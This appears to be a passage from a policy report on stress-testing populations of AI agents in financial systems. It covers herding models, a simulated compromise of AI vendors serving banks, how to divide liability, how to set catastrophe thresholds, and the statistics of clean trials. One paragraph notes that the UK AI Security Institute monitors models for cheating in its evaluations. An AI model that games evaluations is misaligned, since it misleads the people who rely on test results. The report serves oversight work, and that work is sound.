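Both terms depend on conditions. In their example, an agent's permissions allow 1 unit of harm and its safeguards can cover 1.5. In calm conditions, only 30% of the potential harm is active and the safeguards work fully, so the mismatch is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 and the agent is well protected. Under stress, with no change to the agent's design, the potential harm rises to 2.2 units and the safeguards are only 40% effective, so the mismatch is 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6 and the agent is badly exposed.

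The measure adds up all the agents' mismatches and takes the expected shortfall of the total. It keeps types of harm separate, and irreversible harm has its own probability limit. But adding the mismatches lets one agent's spare safeguards offset another's having too few. If one firm's agent has a mismatch of −1.2 and another firm's has 1.0, the total is −0.2, which looks safe even though the first firm's reviewers don't check the second firm's agent. A tester should therefore also report the sum of only the positive mismatches.

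The other measure is a statistical formula that estimates the population's worst losses from a few observable conditions across the whole system. These include how common attacks are, how many agents share a model, how long agents work between human checks and how freely they can message each other. Nagaraj and Lee have not fitted the formula, because doing so would require records of real incidents in each field.

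If the two measures disagree, the observable conditions are missing something that matters. In a simulation, these conditions explained 95% of the variation in the built-up measure when they captured every important influence, and 53% when a hidden factor also affected the agents. A supervisor who investigates a persistent gap might find that many firms' agents buy data from the same small supplier.

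Agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence than Nagaraj and Lee suggest, because their proof treats the built-up measure as the true risk. If no firm has listed the data supplier and it has never failed, both measures will omit it and may agree perfectly. Neither is an outcome metric, since one comes from the agents' permissions and safeguards and the other from a formula. A tester still has to apply a shock and see whether the losses match the measures.

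### Outcomes for the whole system

For price moves, the useful measure is the extra fall the agents cause, which a tester can find by simulating the same shock with and without them. In Wang and Saxena's market, 400 agents added 8.1 percentage points to a fall that other traders had started. A pass mark based on the total fall would also penalize agents for any part of the fall that bad news justified.

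**Lost liquidity.** A market is liquid if people can trade in it without moving the price much. Suppose selling $10 million of a bond normally lowers its price by 0.2% but would lower it by 3% during a shock. The last traded price may look steady during the shock because nobody is trading, so a tester should measure both that price and how much a sale would lower it. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that trading agents could threaten the supply of liquidity, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

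The **share of a vital service that is unavailable** should count the people who can't get the service from any provider. If pharmacy chains with 40% of a region's customers stop working, and the other chains can serve half of those customers, 20% of the service is unavailable. Adding up the outages at each firm would give 40%.

**Number of firms failing together.** The tester records the largest number of firms that are below their own hurdles at the same time. If ten firms fail in the same hour, customers may have no other firm to use, even though the same ten failures on different days may cause little disruption. The tester also needs to report the size of the failing firms, because one large payment company can matter more than 15 small ones.

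### A compromised AI vendor in a simulated banking system

The choice between these outcomes can change a test's result. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) simulated an attack on companies that supply AI services to banks. The artificial system has 60 vendors, 220 banks, 2,476 links between vendors and banks, and 1,400 financial exposures between banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, which sells software to banks.

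The attack starts at one or two vendors and can spread to other vendors that share a bank with them. A compromised vendor may impair the banks it serves, and badly impaired banks pass losses to other banks exposed to them. A bank defaults if those losses exceed a set share of its capital. Leytes ran each of six scenarios 20 times.

| Scenario | Banks impaired, on average | Average loss | Loss at the 95th percentile |
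|---|---|---|---|
| One top vendor | 128 (58%) | $1,612 billion | $3,104 billion |
| One mid-ranking vendor | 71 (32%) | $194 billion | $612 billion |
| One low-ranking vendor | 12 (5%) | $0 | $0 |
| Two top vendors | 187 (85%) | $3,021 billion | $5,890 billion |
| One top vendor, repairs take twice as long | 152 (69%) | $2,342 billion | $4,774 billion |
| One top vendor, more links between banks | 141 (64%) | $2,113 billion | $4,418 billion |

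The failure of a low-ranking vendor impaired 12 banks but caused no financial loss, so a pass mark based only on losses would miss the disruption to the banks' customers. The failure of a top vendor impaired 128 banks, but only about eight defaulted. The number of firms that failed together is therefore 128 if failure means impairment, or about eight if it means default.

The dollar figures are not forecasts. Leytes did not calibrate the data to any country, and with 20 runs, the 95th percentile depends on the worst one or two. The averages for the three single-vendor scenarios are also identical to those Leytes reports for a set of 150 runs. Separate runs would almost never match so exactly, so it is unclear how many runs produced the averages.

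The largest problem is that the attack spreads between vendors more easily than a shared customer would usually allow. Each vendor shares at least one bank with about 41 others. A compromised vendor has a 10% chance per day of infecting each of them and an 18% chance per day of recovering, so by Leytes's formula it would infect about 0.10 × 41 ÷ 0.18 = 23 others. At the peak of the top-vendor scenario, 43 of the 60 vendors were compromised, so the result shows what happens when most of the AI supply industry fails.

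### Herding

Traders herd when they follow the crowd instead of their own information. Nagaraj and Lee describe a 2025 experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave AI models a test designed for finance professionals. The models followed their private information in 61–97% of decisions, compared with 46–51% for the humans. Chains of traders copying each other accounted for 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the humans'.

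When instructed to maximize profit, the models began to follow the crowd in situations where doing so was profitable. Testers should therefore use the instructions firms actually give their agents. Models can also make the same mistake without watching each other. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, about a quarter of all decisions became errors, apparently because the models had learned the colors' usual meanings.

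Nagaraj and Lee simulated what herding could do to a population in which every agent has a different model and no shock hits them all directly. Each agent's loss is its own loss, which averages $150 if one unit is again $1,000, plus a fraction λ of the other agents' average loss. The population's average loss L must then satisfy

L = $150 + λL, so L = $150 ÷ (1 − λ).

In calm conditions λ is 0.1 and the average loss is $167. Stress has a 3% chance of occurring, and it raises λ to 0.6 and the loss to $375. The expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases is $292, which is $119 more than the expected loss of $173. Using different models doesn't remove the shared risk, because the agents all become more responsive to each other at the same time.

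Splitting the agents into 16 groups, each with an independent chance of stress, cut the excess from $119 to $23, and 64 groups cut it to $11. But a market-wide shock would hit every group at once. The whole result also depends on the untested assumption that agents follow each other more under stress. If λ were constant, agents with no common shock would have higher losses on average, but a large population would have no excess in the worst cases.

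Investors may also rush to sell because they expect others to sell first. In a theoretical model, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, let each investor either stay in a market or run. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run is larger than the system can withstand. AI investors always get out if they try, while slower humans sometimes don't. The system has a crisis if its resilience is below

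(cost of staying ÷ payoff if no crisis occurs) × (human share × human success rate + AI share).

Suppose that staying costs half as much as it pays and that humans get out 60% of the time. With only humans, the threshold is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If half the investors are AI, it rises to 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 40%. A market that can withstand 35% of investors running is therefore safe with only humans but not with the mixed population.

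In the same model, more accurate information makes the change more abrupt, so crossing the threshold takes the population from almost no one running to almost everyone running. A population could remain stable after a 7% fall in prices and collapse after an 8% fall. Testers should therefore try shocks of several sizes.

The Bank of England is working on simulations of this kind. In April, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank and its international counterparts were studying what conditions might lead trading agents to herd and amplify stress (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). The work could also explore whether agents' objectives should take public policy into account. The letter gives no design, results or pass mark. By November, the Financial Policy Committee was examining what happens when agents at different institutions respond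 to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### System-wide exercises in the UK and France

The Bank of England ran its first system-wide exercise from June 2023 to November 2024. Its second, on private markets, should finish in 2027, according to Claims Journal. French authorities began theirs in October 2025 and expected to complete it in summer 2026.

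In the first UK exercise, the scenario was severe enough that most participants had to act to restore their cash or capital, but no single price moved more than it had over some past ten-day period. Participants also learned that a mid-sized hedge fund had defaulted, and this news strongly influenced how banks responded. The French scenario is a 1-in-1,000 event over ten business days, and participants receive only market data, with no explanation of the shock. A test of AI agents could run the shock both with and without an explanation, because agents that read the news may behave differently when they know the cause.

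Participants in both exercises thought two rounds were necessary. Firms first describe how they would respond, and the authorities work out the combined effect of those responses. Firms can then revise their plans. With AI agents, a tester could run the agents instead of asking firms for predictions, and could repeat the rounds until prices settle.

Neither exercise gives individual participants a pass or fail. The Banque de France and the Bank of England say that a clear promise to use the results only to understand the system as a whole helps secure good participation. But they acknowledge that firms may check their projections less carefully when the results have no consequences for them.

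Some firms may also not take part, particularly when participation is voluntary or important foreign firms are outside the authorities' reach. The Bank of England scaled up the answers it received to represent the wider market. Doing the same in a test of AI agents would be risky, because the missing firms might use a different model and react differently.

The results can still lead to action. The Bank used its first exercise to support a discussion paper on changes to the market for repo on UK government bonds. But if a population of agents failed such a test, no particular firm would have to fix anything.

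### Who fails when the population fails

Suppose a false report makes the agents of three firms sell shares in the same company. The market can absorb $60 million of sales before the price falls below the hurdle. Firm A's agents sell $60 million, Firm B's sell $30 million and Firm C's sell $10 million. Each firm would pass if tested alone, but their combined sales of $100 million exceed the limit by $40 million.

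| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the shock | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Cut required by equal shares | $13.3 million | $13.3 million | $13.3 million |
| Cut required by marginal contribution | $20 million | $15 million | $5 million |

Equal shares are simple, but here they require C to cut more than it sells. They also give a firm little reason to improve, since it bears only a third of any excess it causes.

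Shares by marginal contribution depend on how much each firm adds to the excess when it enters the test. If the firms enter in the order A, B, C, then firm A causes no excess, B adds $30 million and C adds $10 million. If the order is C, B, A, then A adds all $40 million. The figure in the table for each firm is its average over the six possible orders, known as its Shapley value.

This is fairer but harder to calculate and explain. Three firms have eight combinations, including the one with no firms, but 20 firms have more than a million, so a tester would have to sample random orders. A firm's share also depends on its competitors. If B left the market, A's share would fall from $20 million to $5 million even though A had changed nothing.

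If all three firms use the same model and a flaw in it made the agents believe the report, a duty on the provider may work best, because correcting the flaw would remove the whole excess. The Shapley method is a poor guide here because it divides responsibility for a result and doesn't identify the cheapest way to prevent it. If the provider were included as a fourth participant, the method would assign it only a third of the excess.

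Providers could have a duty to release updates gradually or repair faults within a fixed time. Leytes proposes strict limits on how long the most important vendors can take to fix a compromise, and extra capital for banks that depend heavily on a high-risk vendor. Combining the two makes sense because the provider controls the fault, while each bank decides how much to rely on the provider and whether to arrange a substitute.

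Regulators need authority over the provider to enforce its duty. UK rules allow the Treasury to designate companies as critical third parties, which the financial regulators then oversee. Breeden wrote in April that an AI provider could qualify, but that the Treasury had not yet designated any company. Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* that a minister told the Treasury Committee the government expected to make its first decisions in 2026. Without that authority, regulators can only require the provider's customers to depend on it less or demand better terms from it.

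The tester has to find the cause of the losses before assigning any duty, and total losses are not enough to identify it. Nagaraj and Lee point out that herding, a shared fault and agent-to-agent spread can all produce the same pattern in the totals. The tester can separate them by changing one condition at a time. If losses stay the same when agents can't message each other but disappear when the firms use different models, the shared model is the likely cause, and its provider should carry the main duty. If the excess losses come from too many firms selling at once, dividing the duty by each firm's marginal contribution is more suitable.

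### Why a diversity index is not an outcome

A regulator could avoid these problems by setting a minimum for the diversity of models in a population. The Herfindahl index, a common measure of concentration, adds the squares of the models' shares. Four models with 25% each give 0.25, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52. Nagaraj and Lee include an index of this type among the conditions in their system-wide formula, where it helps predict losses but doesn't measure them.

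Concentration affects how much damage an attack does. In Leytes's simulation, an attack on ten randomly chosen low-ranking vendors impaired about 27 banks, compared with 128 for an attack on one top vendor. But two populations with the same concentration index of 0.25 can have very different outcomes. One cloud outage stops 25% of the agents if each of the four models runs in a separate cloud, but all of them if the models share that cloud.

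Different models may also behave alike under stress. Qiu and Han (2026), in *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, argue that trading agents whose forecasts vary in normal times can still converge when markets are stressed, because they interpret market data in similar ways. Their similarity index combines how agents interpret the market, what they forecast and how they control risk. The researchers chose the weights for these components rather than estimating them from data.

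An index of this kind depends heavily on the market conditions used to calculate it. Suppose two agents' interpretations differ by 0.5 in normal conditions and not at all under stress, and that 1% of the data comes from stressed periods. Qiu and Han's distance formula takes the square root of the average squared difference:

√(0.99 × 0.5²) = 0.497.

These two agents would react identically in a crisis, yet their result is almost the same as for agents that always differ by 0.5. Qiu and Han suggest giving stressed conditions more weight, but then someone has to decide in advance which conditions count as stressed.

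A pass mark for diversity would also be easy to meet without reducing risk. A firm could send half its routine tasks to a second model and keep every large payment on the first. Diversity indices, like other exposure indicators, are more useful for choosing what to test, such as the failure of a model that 70% of agents share.

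## How the thresholds could be set

The thresholds in the earlier examples, such as 600 affected agents across 300 runs, are round numbers that illustrate the arithmetic. A regulator would need a reason for each one. Other industries have based their limits on past losses, the harm users can bear, a tolerable probability, the record of people doing the same work, or a comparison of costs and benefits.

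An example with invented figures can show how far these methods disagree on one threshold, the number of catastrophic payments a tester should accept. Suppose a platform's agents make a billion payments a year, and a payment counts as catastrophic if it is unauthorized, irreversible and costs $20 million.

### Past losses plus a margin

International regulators used past losses to help set the 4.5% minimum for bank capital. The Basel Committee's *Calibrating regulatory minimum capital requirements and capital buffers* (2010) describes how a working group collected banks' profits and losses in seven countries, divided them by risk-weighted assets, and found, for each country, the loss that only 1% of results exceeded. The median across countries was about 4%, or 5% without the one country where even this result was a profit. In *How Were the Basel 3 Minimum Capital Requirements Calibrated?*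 (2011), Hirtle, who chaired the working group, considers 4.5% consistent with these losses after allowing for new rules that tend to raise risk-weighted assets.

The margin is a buffer of at least another 2.5%, so that a bank can still meet its minimum after a severe downturn. Of 73 large banks in the 2007–2009 crisis, 20 made a cumulative pre-tax loss. Their median loss was 2.5% of risk-weighted assets and the average was 4.6%, while one bank lost almost 26%. The group did not say which of these losses a buffer should cover. The size needed also depends on the buffer's purpose. Typical losses in the more systemic crises were 4–5%, but banks would have needed 7–12% to absorb their losses and keep lending at a reasonable rate.

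Short records are the main weakness of this method. In the country where the 99th-percentile result was a profit, a regulator with no other data might have concluded that banks needed no capital. Most samples had 200 to 600 observations, and the Basel Committee notes that it takes at least 1,000 observations to find the loss exceeded once in 1,000 cases. The data also missed some losses of failed banks, and government rescues had reduced others, so the past looked safer than it was. An operator of AI agents with three years of monthly records has only 36 observations, many from models it no longer uses.

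Past losses are also better for sizing a reserve than for limiting harm. A limit set at the damage agents did in their worst year would make a repeat of that year acceptable, so the limit needs a margin below the record. Suppose the platform's agents have made a billion payments, and two were catastrophic. A regulator who requires half that rate would allow one catastrophe per billion payments, or ten a decade at the current volume. But two events are weak evidence, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per billion.

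### The harm that users can bear

A regulator can instead base the thresholds on what users can withstand, as UK banks do when they set impact tolerances. This method needs no record of past failures, so it suits a new technology.

Suppose the platform's customers would accept a fee of 0.6 cents per payment to fund compensation. The fee would raise $6 million a year, enough to compensate for 0.3 catastrophes a year, or three a decade. The hurdle would then be one catastrophe per 3.3 billion payments.

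The average hides differences between users and between years. If a catastrophe happens in the first year, the fund will have at most $6 million of the $20 million it needs. A large retailer could wait for the rest, but a small firm might go bankrupt. The method also works only for harm that money can repair.

### A tolerable probability

For rare disasters, regulators often decide how frequently one may happen and work backwards:

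maximum rate = tolerable events per year ÷ actions per year.

If a platform handles one billion payments a year and may have at most one catastrophe a decade, the maximum rate is 0.1 ÷ 1 billion, or one catastrophe per ten billion payments. If its volume doubles, the maximum rate has to halve.

Aircraft regulators went one step further and divided the total among possible causes. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces its limit for catastrophic failures to British officials who were certifying Concorde in the 1960s:

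1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so such faults should cause less than one accident per 10 million hours.
3. If no more than 100 different system failures could be catastrophic, each may happen at most once per billion hours.

By the same logic, if there were 100 ways for the platform's agents to make a catastrophic payment, each would get a limit of one in a trillion. The 10% and the 100 in the aircraft calculation were rough assumptions, but the FAA still uses the result because aircraft designed under it, along with other safety rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. No limit for AI agents has a comparable service record yet, and attackers can create new causes of failure after the test.

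*Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective* (Callan, 1997) summarizes the 1986 policy of US nuclear regulators, which set goals for the risk to people living near a plant. Their risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, and a similar goal covers cancer. In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also approved a benchmark for core damage, an earlier stage of an accident, of one case per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Core damage is easier to estimate than deaths because the calculation can ignore what happens after the core melts.

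A tester of AI agents could likewise set a threshold for an earlier, more frequent event, such as an agent gaining access to an account from which it could make a catastrophic payment. The nuclear benchmark also has two weaknesses that matter for agents. It applies to each reactor, so 100 reactors that just meet it would have one core-damage accident a century on average, and 1,000 would have one a decade. It is also an annual average, which can hide short periods of much higher risk. Callan, the agency's executive director for operations, noted that such periods can occur, for example during certain temporary reactor configurations.

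Electricity planners in North America often aim for a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. ReliabilityFirst (2008), a regional body that oversees grid reliability, requires planners to add up the probability of a shortage at the peak hour of every day in the year and get a total of 0.1. Ten hot days with a 1% risk each would reach that total. According to the energy nonprofit RMI, federal regulators approved the standard in 2011, and it has remained the only regional one of its kind.

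This sum treats a brief shortage in one town like a day-long shortage across several states. It also misses growing risks outside peak hours, according to a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation and the National Academy of Engineering described in Utility Dive. A limit of one catastrophic payment a decade would have a similar gap if it counted a $2 billion payment the same as a $20 million one, so it should also cap the size of the loss.

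### The record of people doing the same work

Many people would accept AI agents that are at least as safe as the humans they replace. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is stricter than matching the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. Under the 1986 nuclear policy, the risks of nuclear power should similarly be comparable to or lower than those of other viable ways to generate electricity.

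Suppose clerks make one catastrophic payment in every 200 million. A team that handles 10 million payments a year would make one every 20 years. At the same rate, the platform's agents, which handle 1 billion payments a year, would make five a year. Each payment is as safe as before, but society has far more catastrophes unless the agents have replaced a hundred such teams.

Two groups with the same average results can also carry different risks, because agents that share a model can all make the same error at once, while clerks mostly err independently. A fair test would put both groups through the same shock and compare their worst results as well as their averages.

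Reid and colleagues recommend comparing agents with suitable baselines, but records of human error may be hard to find because few firms measure their employees' errors as closely as a tester would measure an agent's. For much office work, someone would have to collect the baseline first, ideally before agents replace the employees who could supply it.

### Costs against benefits

Regulators can also tighten a limit until the next improvement costs more than the harm it prevents. The Basel Committee had a separate study of the costs and benefits of higher capital to consider alongside its loss data. The payments platform might have these options, each of which adds to the one above:

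| Safeguards | Catastrophes per decade | Yearly cost of safeguards | Expected yearly loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic checks | 50 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Delay before large payments | 10 | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Human approval of large payments | 2 | $18 million | $4 million | $22 million |
| Second, independent approval | 1 | $25 million | $2 million | $27 million |

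Human approval gives the lowest total cost, so the threshold would be two catastrophes a decade, or one per five billion payments. The second approval costs another $7 million a year and prevents one catastrophe a decade, or $70 million per catastrophe prevented. It is worthwhile if the full cost of a catastrophe, including harm to outsiders, is above $70 million. Setting the threshold this way therefore requires putting a price on irreversible harm, which people may reasonably refuse to do.

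A regulator can learn something from the cost of tightening a limit without putting a price on the harm. In a simplified model by Nagaraj and Lee, each extra unit of a safeguard removes the same fraction of the remaining recoverable harm. The added cost of a tighter limit is then

(unit cost of the safeguard ÷ its effectiveness) × ln(old limit ÷ new limit).

Every halving of the limit therefore adds the same amount to the cost. The cheapest design that meets all the limits costs 8.88 in arbitrary units. By this formula, tightening the limit on data exposure by a fifth would add about 0.27 units, while the same change to the limit on compliance breaches would add 0.19. Tightening the limit on catastrophes would at first cost nothing, because the limit on financial losses already requires the firm to prevent 99% of catastrophic transfers, while the catastrophe limit alone would require only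 90%.

A risk committee should ask for these figures before it fixes any limit. It has little reason to leave a limit loose when a tighter one costs nothing, and where tightening is expensive, it can decide openly whether the extra safety is worth the cost. The numbers in the model are illustrative, though, and real safeguards may become less effective as a firm adds more, so later halvings could cost more than earlier ones.

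### Comparing the answers

| Method | Payments per catastrophe allowed | Catastrophes per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Record of human clerks | 200 million | 50 |
| Half the agents' past rate | 1 billion | 10 |
| Harm that users can bear | 3.3 billion | 3 |
| Costs against benefits | 5 billion | 2 |
| Tolerable probability | 10 billion | 1 |

Different inputs would change the order, but a wide spread is likely because two of the methods, the human record and past losses, are based on what has happened, while the other three depend on what people are willing to accept or pay.

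The Basel Committee working group thought that combining many estimates would give better results than using any single one. A simple average would work poorly here because the human record would dominate it, giving 13 catastrophes a decade. A regulator could instead treat the human record as the loosest limit it would ever consider, and require operators to explain why they can't meet the strictest estimate. Any limit looser than the cost-benefit result would be hard to defend, since the safeguards that keep catastrophes to two a decade save more than they cost.

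### When a rate should become a prohibition

A tester can't directly observe a rate of one in 10 billion, and many safeguards can't achieve it. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, human review alone still leaves a catastrophe rate of about 0.066%, or 660 per million sessions. An operator that runs a million sessions a year and can tolerate one catastrophe a decade would need a rate of one in 10 million, which is 6,600 times lower.

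Because of that gap, Nagaraj and Lee would replace the rate with a requirement that agents be unable to perform the act. An operator can withhold the permission and can also send irreversible payments through a separate system with its own authorization and no agents.

In aviation, the FAA similarly requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, and it almost never grants an exception because the calculated probability is low. Even a calculated rate of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. An equivalent rule for an agent population would require that no single faulty update, stolen password or provider outage can cause a catastrophe. A tester can introduce each of these faults in turn, without estimating how often it occurs.

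Forbidding agents to make irreversible payments doesn't remove all the risk. If people make the payments instead, they will also make mistakes. With 10,000 such payments a year and one catastrophic error in 100,000, human error alone would use up an allowance of one catastrophe a decade. A prohibition also covers only the acts that someone thought to forbid, and agents may find another way to the same result. The tester should therefore count catastrophes from every route, including human error.

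### Thresholds for frontier AI

Rules for the most capable AI models mostly set thresholds for the model, not for the harm that a population of agents causes. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training compute is an exposure indicator, useful for deciding which models need scrutiny.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to comply with the act, comes closer to a pass mark. Developers who sign it write their own acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. They normally define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must justify why a level of risk is acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in their assessment and for safeguards that underperform. If the risk isn't acceptable,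 they must reduce it before going ahead. The code contains no maximum probability or loss.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must publish how they assess whether a model could contribute to such an incident, but the law sets no maximum acceptable probability. Company frameworks also focus on capabilities. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), one "High" threshold is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger safeguards before release.

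Testers of agent populations could copy the written justification, the safety margin and the link between each tier and particular safeguards. Capability thresholds themselves are less useful to them, because a model has the same capabilities whether it runs ten isolated agents or a million connected ones. When developers write their own criteria, two developers can also reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

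### Who should decide

Reid and colleagues let each organization decide how much risk to accept. Their 2025 guidance covers agents under one organization's control, where this is reasonable if the organization bears most of the losses. It is less reasonable when a fault can spread to other firms. In Nagaraj and Lee's theoretical model, firms whose agents can infect each other invest too little in prevention, because each firm pays the full cost of its safeguards but receives only part of the benefit. The shortfall grows with an agent's reach.

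Thresholds that platforms set separately can also add up to an unacceptable total. If 50 platforms each allow themselves one catastrophe a decade, society could have five a year. Some authority has to set a limit for the total, divide it among the platforms, and adjust the shares as platforms grow or new ones enter.

The history of the nuclear benchmark suggests how to divide the work. An advisory committee proposed the core damage figure in 1987, the regulator's staff built a plan around it, and the commissioners approved it. Experts can estimate what a limit would cost and how many events it would allow, but they have no special authority to say that one catastrophe a decade is acceptable. For harm to outsiders, a public body should make that decision after hearing from the people at risk as well as from operators. Firms can set their own limits for losses they alone would bear.

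### Limits that depend on authority and reach

Nagaraj and Lee would sort agents by how long they work without a human check, whether their actions are reversible, and how much they can reach. An agent that makes irrevocable payments belongs in a stricter tier than one that drafts internal memos, even if both use the same model. For financial harm, a regulator can calculate each limit from a yearly allowance:

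maximum failure rate = tolerable yearly harm ÷ (actions per year × harm per failure).

With an allowance of $1 million a year for each group of agents, the limits could be:

| Agents' work | Actions per year | Harm per failure | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting memos | 1 million | $100 | 1 in 100 |
| Issuing refunds | 10 million | $100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Paying suppliers | 10 million | $100,000 | 1 in a million |

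An operator could try to stay in a looser tier by dividing one large population into several small ones, so agents that share a model or a set of permissions should be counted as one population. Limits on single sessions can't replace a limit on the whole population. When Nagaraj and Lee made attacks on different sessions more likely to coincide, the per-session limits all held, even though the population's worst total losses depend on such coincidences.

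### Bands and trial years

With a single pass mark of $20 million, a population that loses $19.9 million passes and one that loses $20.1 million fails, although the difference may be noise. Bank regulators make the cutoff more gradual with a capital buffer. Hirtle explains that when a bank's capital falls into the buffer above its 4.5% minimum, restrictions on its dividends tighten as the capital shrinks. NERC proposes three risk bands for electricity shortages. According to *Evolving planning criteria for a sustainable power grid* (2026), the risk is low if expected unmet demand is close to zero, medium up to 0.002% of total demand, and high above that. If the payments platform applied the same 0.002% limit to payments that its agents failed to complete, the medium band would end at 20,000 failed payments a year.

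A regulator could use bands like these for losses in a stress test:

- **Up to $20 million:** no new restrictions.
- **$20–50 million:** no new agents, lower spending limits and another test within three months.
- **Over $50 million:** no payments without human approval until the population passes.

With bands, a small measurement error near $20 million would lead to a temporary restriction instead of a shutdown. Bands suit losses that vary by degree but not a hard limit, because an operator shouldn't get a milder penalty for making only one prohibited irreversible transfer.

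When nobody knows where to set the thresholds, a regulator can run the test for a few years and publish the results without a pass mark. The Basel Committee planned a long trial of its leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets, before settling the final figure. The early evidence was weak, because its working group looked for a ratio that separated banks that later got into serious trouble from the others, but accepted any value that correctly classified at least half of each group, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

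Trial years for agent populations could produce the same kind of evidence. After several rounds, a regulator could check whether populations with high branching ratios or long queues went on to have more real incidents, and drop the measures that didn't predict them. Because the models will change during the trial, the regulator would learn more about which measures work than about how safe any one model is. Serious incidents may also be too rare to determine the exact thresholds.

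A trial needs an end date, or operators may come to assume that there will never be a pass mark. Hard limits, such as a ban on agents publishing medical records, should apply from the first day because regulators don't need three years of data to set them. Reid and colleagues also recommend tests that increase exposure in stages. A regulator could start by letting agents make payments of up to $100 without approval, and raise the limit to $1,000 only after a year of published results.

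## How a pass or fail result could be defended

Once a regulator has set a pass mark, an operator whose agents fail may argue that the test was unfair. If the agents pass, the operator's customers may ask how much the result is worth. Both are likely to question the number of trials first.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

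(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can reject it with 95% confidence.

Sixty clean trials put an upper bound of 4.9% on the failure rate, which supports a claim of "below 5%" and nothing stronger. Srivastava calculates that it takes 299 clean trials to support a rate below 1%, and 2,995 for one below 0.1%. A claim of "below 1 in 10,000" needs about 30,000. The payments platform's strictest limit, one catastrophe per 10 billion payments, would need 30 billion clean trials, or 30 years of the platform's payments.

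One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so 30,000 trials with a single failure support only "below 1 in 6,300". Testers should fix the number of trials beforehand, because after seeing a failure they may be tempted to add more until the bound looks acceptable. Srivastava also requires testers to fix the threshold in advance. If the upper bound is above the threshold, he treats the claim as unresolved, not as safe. Sixty clean trials against a threshold of 1 in 10,000 are therefore neither a pass nor a fail.

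The calculation assumes that the tester notices every failure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to find models cheating in its evaluations, and checked it against examples that staff had identified by hand. AISI still treats the monitor's count as a lower bound. If a monitor catches half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after 60 trials with no detected failures doubles to almost 10%.

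### When 10,000 agents are worth 99 trials

Agents that share a model, a data feed or a marketplace do not fail independently. Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation, ρ, between agents in the same run. It is 0 if one agent's failure reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if they all fail or all succeed. With m agents in each run,

effective trials = total number of agents ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

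If outcomes for agents in the same run have a correlation of 0.1, ten runs of 1,000 agents give about as much information as 99 independent trials (10,000 ÷ 100.9). If no agent fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, not the 0.03% that 10,000 independent trials would give.

| Correlation within a run | Independent trials that ten runs are worth | Bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
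| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 910 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 99 | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% |

The bound is so high because agents can share a fault. Suppose a data feed is corrupted in some runs, and 13% of the agents fail in those runs as a result. Ten clean runs show only that the feed is corrupted in fewer than 26% of runs, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 26% × 13%, or 3.4%. The correlation in this case is about 0.1.

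The formula is approximate, and the exact bound depends on how failures cluster. If the failure rate varied smoothly from run to run (a beta-binomial model), the bound would be about 0.7%, still more than 20 times the naive figure. A tester who doesn't know how failures cluster should use the higher bound.

Adding agents to an already large run provides little extra evidence. If outcomes within a run have a correlation of 0.1, a run of 100 agents is equivalent to 9.2 independent trials and a run of 1,000 to 9.9. A tester with capacity for 10,000 agents would therefore learn more from 100 runs of 100, equivalent to 917 trials, than from 10 runs of 1,000, equivalent to 99. However, small runs can miss faults that spread only in a large population, so the tester also needs some runs at full size.

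The tester can't estimate the correlation from a test with no failures. Blocked attempts can help, since they happen more often than failures. The tester can also apply a harsher shock that makes some agents fail and see whether the failures occur in the same runs.

### False passes and false fails

A false pass approves a population that is in fact unsafe, and a false fail rejects one that is in fact safe. Combining several hurdles makes false fails more common. If a safe population faces five independent hurdles and each has a 5% chance of failing it by mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is

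1 − 0.95^5 = 23%.

The true figure could be anywhere from 5%, if the mistakes always coincide, to 25%, if they never do. If the hurdles are independent, the tester would have to cut each one's false-fail rate to about 1% to keep the total at 5%. With the same number of trials, more unsafe populations would then pass. Extra hurdles also add little protection against a population with a single weakness, because only the hurdle that measures that weakness is likely to catch it.

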